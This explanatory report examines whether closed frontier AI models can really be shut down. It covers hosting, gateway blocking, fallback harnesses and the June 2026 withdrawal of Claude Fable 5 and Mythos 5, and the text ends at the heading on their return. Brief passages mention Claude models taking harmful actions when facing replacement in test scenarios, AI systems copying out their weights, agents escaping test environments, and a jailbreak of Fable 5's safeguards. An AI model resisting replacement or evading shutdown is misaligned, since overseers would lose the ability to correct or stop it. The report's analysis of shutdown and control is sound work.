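# Can closed frontier AI models really be shut down?

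## What shutting down a model means, and why closed models are said to allow it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. The companies that make the strongest ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep them private and sell access over the internet. Other developers, including the leading Chinese ones, publish models for anyone to download. People who favour keeping models private often cite safety. They argue that if a model on its developer's servers turns out to be dangerous, the developer can switch it off, whereas nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. How far this is true depends on what "switching off" means, which in turn depends on what a model is and where it runs.

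### Weights, copies and hosts

Training a language model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive.

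Weights stored on a disk do nothing until someone loads them into the memory of a group of AI chips and sends the model requests. Engineers call this serving the model, or inference. One loaded set of weights is a running copy. Each copy can handle many conversations at once, and a popular model runs as many identical copies.

Running one copy of a model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had published. A compressed version needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At its original precision, the model needed eleven, or twelve to handle the longest inputs it accepts. The chips alone cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000. These are early-2025 figures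 for one model, but at those prices a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford to run a private copy.

A model's host is whoever operates the machines it runs on. A person can host a model on their own hardware, rent machines from a cloud company, or leave the hosting to someone else. Most users leave it to someone else and reach the model through a chat application or an API, the interface that connects customers' software to a hosted model. They send and receive text, while the weights stay on the host's machines. The host need not be the developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the company that trains a model, the company that serves it, and the user, because each can do things that the others cannot.

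A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so others can use it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. "Open source" requires more than open weights, and many open-weight releases do not qualify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers who publish their weights often withhold the training data and the full code. These missing parts hardly matter for shutdown, since a new host can run the model without them.

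The customer's side of the exchange is increasingly a program. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. The software around the model, known as the harness, calls the model, runs the tools and keeps the agent's memory. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, points out that a model that "sends an email" only produces a request, and the harness, which holds the account password, sends the email. Cutting off the model or revoking the harness's passwords and permissions can therefore stop an agent, but neither step recalls instructions the agent has already sent.

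### Six scopes of shutdown

Shutting down a model means stopping it from running within a stated scope, and much confusion comes from leaving the scope out. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release, from blocking a single user to destroying the model. Adding the company's own use of the model to that list yields six scopes.

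The narrowest kind of shutdown is closing a single account. The host stops answering that customer's requests but keeps answering everyone else's. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, it announced that it would cut off customers who used its models for harassment, spam and similar purposes.

Throttling affects more users but restricts each one less. For example, the host may limit the number of prompts per hour or the number of applications that can build on the model. Alongside throttling, O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on the model's abilities, such as filtering dangerous outputs or barring it from using tools. The model still runs, but these measures are meant to slow or prevent harm.

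Withdrawing a model from the public means removing it from every product and from the API. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models that businesses have built into their work.

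After the public loses access to a model, staff at the company that made it may still use it to write code and do research. This is called internal deployment, and it often begins before the model is released. The 2023 list omits internal deployment and goes directly from market removal to cutting the power to the machines that host the model.

Stopping every copy of a model is a much larger task, because it includes copies on cloud companies' and customers' machines and any that have been stolen. For an open-weight model, it also includes every copy anyone has downloaded.

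Finally, a developer can delete the weights. It can restart a stopped model by loading the file again, but after a true deletion it would have to repeat the training. Erasing one disk is easy, but Barnett, who asks how one government could prove to another that no copy survives, calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves numerous snapshots. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole process, an insider might have extracted the weights by measuring the hardware from outside.

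### Where the claim comes from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), written at the University of Oxford, gives the fullest early argument for keeping models behind an interface. It starts from the observation that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use. A developer who publishes the model file gives away both, while one who keeps the file on a server and answers requests gives away only the use of the tool.

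Shevlane considers whether a developer could get the same effect by publishing only some parts of a system, and concludes that it could not, because users would know either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

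Shevlane sees two further drawbacks to sharing information. The recipient can pass it on, and the giver cannot take it back. Being unable to take it back is serious because developers are poor at forecasting what a technology will do, and its effects can change as other technologies appear. A developer who has kept the model file private can later change the rules, block a user, or remove an ability that turned out to be unsafe. Shevlane says some control is possible over copies on users' own hardware, for instance through licence keys that expire, but he expects it to be less secure.

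He was generalising from what companies already did. In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering its GPT-3 models through an API. Sales would pay for its research, the models were too large and expensive for most people to run, and using an API felt "inherently safer" than releasing an open-source model "where access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses emerged. The safety argument has been made alongside a commercial one from the start, so it should be examined, but that is hardly a reason to reject it.

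Versions of this argument have since become common. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) held that open-sourcing a model will tend to be riskier than offering it through an API. O'Brien and colleagues limited their list of responses to models behind an interface, because most of them are "largely unenforceable" for downloadable models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) names the inability to rescind access as one of five properties that distinguish open models. The developer and the sites that distribute the weights can stop further downloads, but existing copies remain. The version people now repeat most readily is in a report by Özcan and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which says that released models "cannot be recalled" and come with "no undo button". Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. The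 report cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

The best concrete case comes from OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US government on open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. That is hard to dispute for those models. In the same comment, OpenAI also predicts that today's frontier abilities "will eventually proliferate widely", with or without any one company's consent.

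In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer holding the only copies of a model's weights can respond to any danger found after release, gradually or all at once, up to ending all use of the model everywhere. This matters because no developer can foresee every danger before release, and some arise only afterwards, when users find new ways of building on the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can ever again end all use of the model, however grave the danger.

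This goes well beyond the argument it grew from. Shevlane wrote about what users can do with a model, and OpenAI's 2020 statement and its case against the hackers concern customers and their accounts. Evidence that a company can shut out its users does not show that it can or would stop its own staff and agents from using the model, reach copies on other people's machines, or prove that the weights are gone.

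### What a real shutdown needs

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misleads because it suggests a device, when stopping something dangerous is a practice that also involves people, rules and evidence. He separates what can technically be stopped from who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Shutting down a model that exists in many copies and has competitors requires five things.

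1. Someone must notice that the model is doing harm or is about to. A host whose customer breaks an attack into innocent-looking requests has a working switch and no reason to touch it.
2. Someone who knows must decide to stop it. At a station near Boston in February 2026, Perez recounts, riders passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button.
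3. Whoever decides must have the authority to order the stop and the access to carry it out. In an American chemical plant, federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while a worker who sees the danger first has only the right to refuse to work.
4. The stop must reach every running copy within its scope. A developer that closes its own service does nothing to a copy on a customer's machines.
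5. No equivalent may be ready to take the model's place. A fraudster who loses one account and gets the same help from a rival's model that afternoon has lost very little.

Developers can also create substitutes through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Shevlane listed this among the threats to structured access and suggested limiting the number of queries as a defence. How soon a downloadable substitute appears depends on the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

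The people and systems that must meet these conditions vary with the scope of the shutdown, so a switch can exist for one scope and not for another. To close an account, a host must spot the abuse and change an entry in its own records. When the shutdown covers internal use, the people who must notice the problem and decide to act may also rely on the model for their work. Shutting down copies on other companies' machines involves those companies, which have their own contracts and interests. For agents, Perez finds that the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it.

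A company that can withdraw a model from everyone cannot necessarily block only certain users. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from everyone because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals and, as Rozenshtein explains, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A company that sells API access to an open-weight model can close a customer's account as quickly as OpenAI can, but it cannot keep that customer from loading the same weights on another machine.

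## How a developer switches off a model that runs in thousands of copies

A developer may run thousands of copies of a popular model, but it can cut off public access without switching off each one. All customer requests go through a service in front of the copies, and the developer can set that service to stop passing them on.

### From request to reply

The leading AI companies do not publish full plans of their serving systems, but cloud companies document the tools they offer for serving models, and the basic steps are probably similar.

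When a customer's program sends a question to a hosted model, the request includes the model's name and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The developer's servers check the key, or the login if the request comes from a chat application. The request then goes to a gateway, the entry point for all traffic to the models.

Google Cloud's *Configure Body-Based Routing* describes the next steps in its own product. The gateway takes the model's name from the request and looks for a rule that matches it. The rule points to a pool of interchangeable running copies, and a separate program picks one of them. Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025), which documents an add-on to widely used open-source software for managing programs across many machines, explains how the program chooses. The program compares the copies' queues and memory use, then picks the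 one that can answer fastest or most efficiently. That copy generates the reply, which goes back to the customer.

The model name is only a label. In the Kubernetes design, one group of staff decides which model each public name refers to and another runs the machines, so the first group can withdraw a name without touching any hardware. A request whose name matches no rule gets an error, typically a 404 ("not found"), unless the operator has set a default destination. Customers saw this kind of error when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. One greeting got a normal reply, and the next got a 404 and a suggestion to use Opus 4.8.

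### Where the developer can step in

A developer can interrupt this path at several points. The speeds below are rough estimates based on how such systems generally work.

| Point | Action | How soon it works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Revoke the key or close the account | At the customer's next request, usually within seconds or minutes | That customer's use of the developer's other models |
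| Gateway | Block the model's name | At each customer's next request, once every gateway has the new rule | All harmless use of the model |
| Running copies | Shut down the programs that run them | Within minutes across a large fleet, cutting off replies in progress | Staff use and customized versions that share those copies |
| Machines | Cut the power or the network connection | Almost at once, for machines within reach | Everything else on those machines |
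| Stored weights | Delete the files | No immediate effect, since loaded copies keep running | Any later restart or research |

The gateway is the obvious place to block a model that is being withdrawn from the public. A block there stops only new requests, so a copy that is halfway through a long answer may finish it unless the operator also closes the connection. An agent still loses the model at its next step, because its harness has to send a new request for each step.

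Shutting down a model takes preparation as well as knowing where to intervene. In a 2023 paper, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a company should do once a released model proves dangerous. They borrowed a process from cybersecurity, with stages for preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Before any emergency, the company would decide what should trigger a restriction and who may order it. It would also include the right to restrict access in its contracts and arrange fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the service. Some restrictions would take effect automatically, because certain failures happen too fast for people to respond.

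The paper also describes two hypothetical emergencies. In one, agents built on a company's model are running a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company limits how many prompts customers may send per hour, except for customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In the other, users of a leaked model have learned to defeat the safety filters on a stronger one. The stronger model's developer considers keeping it on for approved customers but decides not to, because attackers could hijack their accounts. Exempting trusted customers makes a shutdown less disruptive, but attackers could regain access through any exempt account.

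### The arithmetic of running copies

An example shows why the number of copies matters so little. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up 1 terabyte (TB) if each were stored in one byte. NVIDIA's eight-chip DGX B300 server has 288 gigabytes of memory per chip, or about 2.3 TB in all. One copy of the model leaves 1.3 TB free for the conversations it is handling. A second copy would fit but leave only 0.3 TB for both, so it is reasonable to count one copy per server. A developer with 10,000 of these servers would run 10,000 copies on 80,000 chips.

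Real models are fairly close to this. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 of NVIDIA's H200 chips as the minimum for running it at one byte per parameter, and an H200 has about half the memory of a B300. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), but stores most of them in half a byte each. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 TB and reports that a single eight-chip B300 server can run the model. Hyperstack also ran it on four servers with older chips, at $64 an hour.

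Now suppose the developer in the example has 20 gateways. To withdraw the model, it has to update 20 sets of rules, whether it runs 100 copies or 100,000. Once the rules have changed, no customer's request reaches any copy. A copy that receives no requests generates nothing, but it stays in memory until someone unloads it or gives the chips to another model.

Leaving the copies loaded also makes the decision easier to reverse. Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 took eleven minutes to start, and a developer that had unloaded its whole fleet would need at least that long to restore service. A developer that had only blocked the model's name could restore service by changing the rules back. This should make developers more willing to act on early, uncertain evidence, at least as far as the engineering is concerned.

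### Copies that one rule can miss

Blocking a name works only if the developer has found every route to the weights.

Large services usually have gateways in several regions and shift traffic elsewhere when one region fails. If a block has reached only some regions, this shift can bring the model back for customers who had lost it. Restoring an old configuration can do the same. *AI Gateway*, a guide for engineers at GitLab, a software company that builds hosted models into its products, warns that redeploying an older version of the company's gateway may similarly undo later security fixes.

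Copies of a model can also run on different types of machine. Anthropic serves Claude on chips made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and InfoQ (2025) reports three overlapping faults in that system in August and September 2025. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, and another was a wrong setting on the Google chips that corrupted some replies for days. Anthropic said the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. These faults affected quality and did not involve a shutdown, but they are a good reason to test a shutdown from outside, in every region and on every type of machine, before announcing that it is complete.

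Batch jobs let a customer submit a large set of requests and collect the answers later, usually at a lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists batch processing for that model at half price. If a batch is already in the queue when the block takes effect, a rule that checks only incoming requests could miss it, so the developer has to clear the queue as well.

Fine-tuned variants of a model, which have extra training for a particular task, often run on the same copies as the original, with a small add-on file. In a Kubernetes guide to serving several models, every variant must have its own name, and the gateway looks up which base model that name belongs to. Blocking only the base model's name could leave the variants running, but the developer can find their names in the lookup list and block those too.

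Old versions are harder to deal with, because the developer has to decide whether they share the fault. Anthropic still serves Claude Fable 5 as a "legacy" model alongside newer ones and does not plan to retire it before June 2027. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in the newest version, going back to an older one may not remove it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a company might also pull previous versions when it could not tell whether they were safe.

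The developer can close all of these gaps if it has a good inventory of its own systems. It may be unable to close them for copies on other companies' machines, because those companies may run gateways that it cannot change.

### Switches at other levels

A developer's gateway is only one of the places where someone could interrupt an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options into levels, from the hardware and buildings a system needs to the software and networks that let it act online. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organizations with the technical control to stop the system at that level. The owner may not be the company that developed the technology.

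Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. On the network, an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many. In a data center, staff can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions disrupt more uninvolved people, so the right choice depends on the incident. For a criminal using a commercial model, CSET's options include blocking their network address, restricting API access, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may call for several broader measures at once, and for coordination among those responsible for them.

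Whoever orders a stop has to know where the incident is coming from and which measure would end it with the least disruption. They also need to know who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A developer can work out most of this in advance for its own customers. This is much harder when the harmful activity runs on someone else's equipment.

Cutting the power is the bluntest of these measures. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. A local cutoff is also easier for the machines' owner than for an outsider. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. In two recent events, data centers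 lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. The authorities could then stop a machine without knowing where it was. But a fault in the signal could also stop every hospital or business that relied on those chips.

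### What keeps running without the model

When a developer withdraws a model, the rest of a customer's agent stays in place. The harness, which holds the agent's memory, passwords and schedule of future jobs, usually runs on machines the customer owns or rents. It can carry on with any model that can do the work.

Some harnesses automatically switch to another model when one stops answering. According to *Model failover*, users of OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal AI agents, can list backup models in order of preference. OpenClaw first retries the same model after a temporary fault, but it can move to the next one on the list if the service reports that the model does not exist. The error Willison received in June appears to be of the second kind, so an OpenClaw agent with a backup listed would probably have continued with another model under the rules the project now documents.

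OpenClaw uses the replacement for one turn of the conversation and tries the original model again on the next, so the agent returns to it as soon as service resumes. Scheduled jobs also use the backup list unless the user has turned this off, so a nightly job could change models while its owner is asleep. OpenClaw normally announces a switch in private conversations but not in group chats.

OpenClaw does not always switch to another model when one fails. If the user has picked a particular model for a session, it reports the failure instead. It also stops when a model gives a final refusal. OpenAI's service has a specific error for cases where an agent may be misinterpreting its task. When OpenClaw receives this error, it halts the conversation and holds any waiting messages until the user has reviewed the findings. Developers could similarly send a distinct error when they withdraw a model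 for safety reasons, so that harnesses would not treat the withdrawal as an ordinary outage. This would still depend on the people who write and run the harnesses to act on the error, and someone using an agent for crime could ignore it.

A service that sits between the customer and the developer can also switch models. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests on to models from many companies. According to its *Model Fallbacks* instructions, a customer can list several models, and by default any error on the first, including one caused by a moderation filter, can trigger the next. One example tries a Claude model first and then MythoMax, a small open-weight model from a different developer.

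Larger businesses may prefer to make the change by hand, which can still be quick. GitLab's engineers can redirect a feature to another provider in about two to five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a normal software release. GitLab's main example moves a Claude model from Google's cloud to Amazon's, so the procedure is meant more for a host's outage than for the loss of a model. But the setting takes a list of model names, so it should work just as well for switching to a different model that GitLab already supports.

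Anthropic also offers fallback, but with tighter limits. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how API customers can name up to three other models to try when Claude Fable 5 declines a request. In the Claude application, Anthropic switches automatically to a less capable model when safety filters block certain requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, but not when they block an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. With its own fallback system, Anthropic can choose a weaker substitute and rule out substitution where it would be dangerous, but it has no such control over a list that a customer keeps in OpenClaw or OpenRouter.

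How much the availability of a replacement model weakens a shutdown depends on where the danger comes from. If the withdrawn model was dangerous because it could break into networks that no other model could, withdrawing it removes most of the threat, even if a weaker model takes its place. The same is true if the model itself had begun to act against its users and the replacement does not share the fault. But if a criminal has set up an agent to send fraudulent emails every morning, many other models can write them, and the agent may keep running without interruption. Stopping it would mean shutting down the harness or revoking its access to the email account, and the model's developer usually controls neither.

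More customers are likely to arrange backups as talk of mandatory kill switches spreads. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organizations to have a plan for any shutdown, which is sensible for a business that depends on one supplier. O'Brien and colleagues gave similar advice in 2023, but they meant falling back on less capable systems or human staff. A customer who writes a backup list today can include the strongest models on the market.

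### Ending service without deleting the weights

The developer still has a model's weights after withdrawing it. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same promise for future models that see significant use inside the company. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to the number it offers. Storing the weights costs little by comparison and lets the company bring an old model back.

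Retiring a model does not always end access to it, either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but all paying users of its chat application could keep using the model and others could request access through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models partly because it hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it does not mean destruction. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic also wants researchers to be able to study old models. After an accident, investigators might need to run the model again to find out what went wrong.

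The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. In such a case, he argues, Anthropic should break its promise to keep them. The objection is strong for a model that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands, but deleting a model with an ordinary fault would add little safety and would destroy useful evidence.

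O'Brien and colleagues listed an option between the two, a ban on putting the model back into service until independent reviewers approve. The ban would keep a developer from restarting a model too soon, but it would not protect the model from theft. Anthropic's commitment does not include such a review and makes no exception for a model withdrawn because it was dangerous.

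## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide, three days after releasing them. The US government had ordered it to keep the models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic saw no way to obey without withdrawing them from everyone. Because outsiders observed and timed the withdrawal, it is the best available test of whether a developer can withdraw a closed model from the public.

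### How the order came about

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that blocked requests related to hacking, including many harmless ones. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use such models to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

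Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

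Anthropic considered the finding minor, since weaker models already on the market could produce the same results. Officials disagreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, according to a source cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

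People at another company spotted the problem, and Anthropic, which could switch the models off, did not think it should. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours on the Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the latest model voluntarily. But an Anthropic source said the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down, in a phone call at 1 pm Eastern, and was told no details of the threat. Anthropic left the models running until Lutnick sent a formal order.

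Anthropic had been more willing to act on a smaller request. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked it to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. A developer loses far less by closing one customer's account than by withdrawing a new flagship model, and it does not have to admit that anything is wrong with the model.

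### Four hours and 38 minutes

Several people and organizations recorded what happened next. Anthropic published the time the letter arrived, and Simon Willison ran the once-a-minute script described earlier. IsDown, a website that collects other companies' service notices, kept copies of two announcements: *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. IsDown gives the time of the first in UTC. In the table, the second time is assumed to be in UTC too.

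| Eastern time, June 12 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government tells Anthropic by phone to withdraw both models within 90 minutes | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| 2:30 pm | The deadline passes with both models still available | Follows from the above |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic's June 12 statement |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces on its status page that it has suspended both models | IsDown |
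| 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still works in Willison's Claude application and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | IsDown |
| 9:57:59 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time | Willison |
| 9:59:00 pm | The script's next request fails, with an error that recommends Opus 4.8 | Willison |

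Willison lost access about four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Axios reported that the models went offline at about 10 pm, as did Herrera and Nolan, which fits his log. The case showed more clearly than any before it that a company could withdraw a widely available frontier model worldwide in one evening.

The 90-minute deadline that many reports mention came with the phone call. It expired almost three hours before the letter arrived, while Anthropic was still disputing the government's case, so it is not evidence of how fast the company could have acted. The letter took effect immediately, but Anthropic kept serving the models for more than four hours afterwards, presumably to foreign nationals as well as Americans.

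Nobody has published an account of how Anthropic spent those hours. Blocking a model's name at the gateway should take minutes, so the company probably spent most of the evening working out what the letter required, drafting an explanation for customers and contacting the cloud companies that also sold the models. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, which Anthropic's lawyers would have needed to discuss. The four hours and 38 minutes are best read as an upper limit on the time the technical work took, and as a realistic estimate of how long a company needs to comply with an unexpected order that arrives on a Friday evening and that it disagrees with.

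Willison could still use Fable 5 for 69 minutes after Anthropic announced that it had suspended the model. Anthropic may have posted the notice when it began the withdrawal, or it may have cut customers off in stages. Willison tested only his own access, so other customers may have lost the model earlier or later. A regulator relying on the status page would have thought the shutdown was complete more than an hour before it was.

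Shutting a model down within an evening is fast enough to stop criminals who would otherwise have used it for months, but it may be too slow against an attack already under way. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized security test, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). But even an authorized test of this kind suggests that a capable model could do a lot of damage between 5:21 and 9:59 pm.

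The conditions also favoured a successful shutdown. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same day. There are no reports of a cloud company refusing to cooperate, or of an agent running on either model trying to keep itself going. The withdrawal was therefore a good test of whether a willing company can carry out a shutdown, but it did not test what happens when the company refuses or the model interferes.

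### Cloud companies and other resellers

Anthropic sells its models through other companies as well as through its own website and API. The AWS notice shows that Anthropic had to ask at least one of these companies to act, and that it asked AWS to revoke the models "for all users in all regions". AWS posted the notice about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. It is unclear when Anthropic first made the request or when the last AWS customer lost access.

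GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, offered Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot. In a note dated June 12, GitHub (2026) told customers that it had suspended the model in every version of Copilot, while Anthropic's other models still worked. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, also offered Fable 5 from June 9 to June 12, as Zheng (2026) recorded in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. Google Cloud and Microsoft's model service, Foundry, must have lost it too, since Anthropic later promised to "re-enable access" on both.

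The withdrawal therefore seems to have reached every major seller of the models. The evidence is weaker for the other sellers than for Anthropic's own API, because nobody is known to have run a script like Willison's against them. Their notices show the day they stopped offering the models but not the minute.

Customers who lost Fable 5 still had Anthropic's older models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that running sessions would end and new queries would go to older versions. Willison's script got an error instead of being redirected, so Anthropic may have redirected people only in its own applications. At 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5, IsDown (2026) logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8, Anthropic's recommended replacement. A rush of displaced users might have caused the errors, but Anthropic's models had also had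 errors on each of the previous five days.

### Use inside Anthropic and the government

Lutnick's order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported an immediate effect at the company, where many foreign-born staff need the models for their work. It is unclear from the public record whether American employees kept using them. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said it was disabling the models for all customers and removing access for all users, but it did not mention its American staff. VentureBeat went further than Anthropic and included internal employees among those who had lost access.

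Some copies probably kept running during the suspension. In that time Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Some of this work could have used the filters alone, but it would be hard to judge how well safeguards contain a model without running the model, so stopping every copy would have made the safeguards harder to fix.

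Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose it. They also said the agency might still have access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. The official who corrected Warner said the agency's security testers had lost Mythos too, because they had been using it through Project Glasswing. Lutnick's order was meant to protect national security and did not bar American citizens from using the models, but American intelligence staff still lost access. The NSA itself had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

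Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, also lost access, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. America's allies kept Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had released to selected partners in April, and organizations outside the United States could still use it while the newer models were off. This was a large exception, because Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release.

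### Costs and protests

Most of the documented harm fell on people using the models to defend computer systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She expected the suspension to leave them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. She also warned that a broad ban on foreign nationals could split up security teams and push people towards less visible workarounds.

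Smaller customers lost work in progress. In *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project*, Cheong and Applegate reported on the head of a British company who lost access to the model in the middle of a project. Such accounts show that the withdrawal disrupted customers' work, but there seems to be no published estimate of its total cost to them.

Withdrawing the models a year after release would almost certainly have been more disruptive. Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" counts everyone who could have used it, and few businesses can rebuild their operations around a new model in three days. GitHub was still introducing it gradually, and business customers could use it only if their administrators enabled it. Like Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, Fable 5 was withdrawn before many people had come to depend on it. Mythos was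 somewhat different, because Glasswing partners had been building it into their security work since April.

Protests began at once. On Sunday, June 14, more than a hundred executives from cybersecurity and technology companies, including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director asking them to lift the ban. They said it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need AI models to answer. The digital-rights group EFF saw the order as an escalation of the administration's "war on Anthropic".

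The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, which had spent months telling the public how dangerous its Mythos models could be. He remarked that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition. Kahn (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* and also noted that the order might make investors warier of Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

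The government acted on evidence that many security experts considered weak, and it faced protests and lost trust as a result. Officials may hesitate longer before another shutdown, even if the evidence is better. The withdrawal also gave other countries a reason to depend less on American models. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said every nation would now be asking what it needed to achieve "sovereignty".

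### The return

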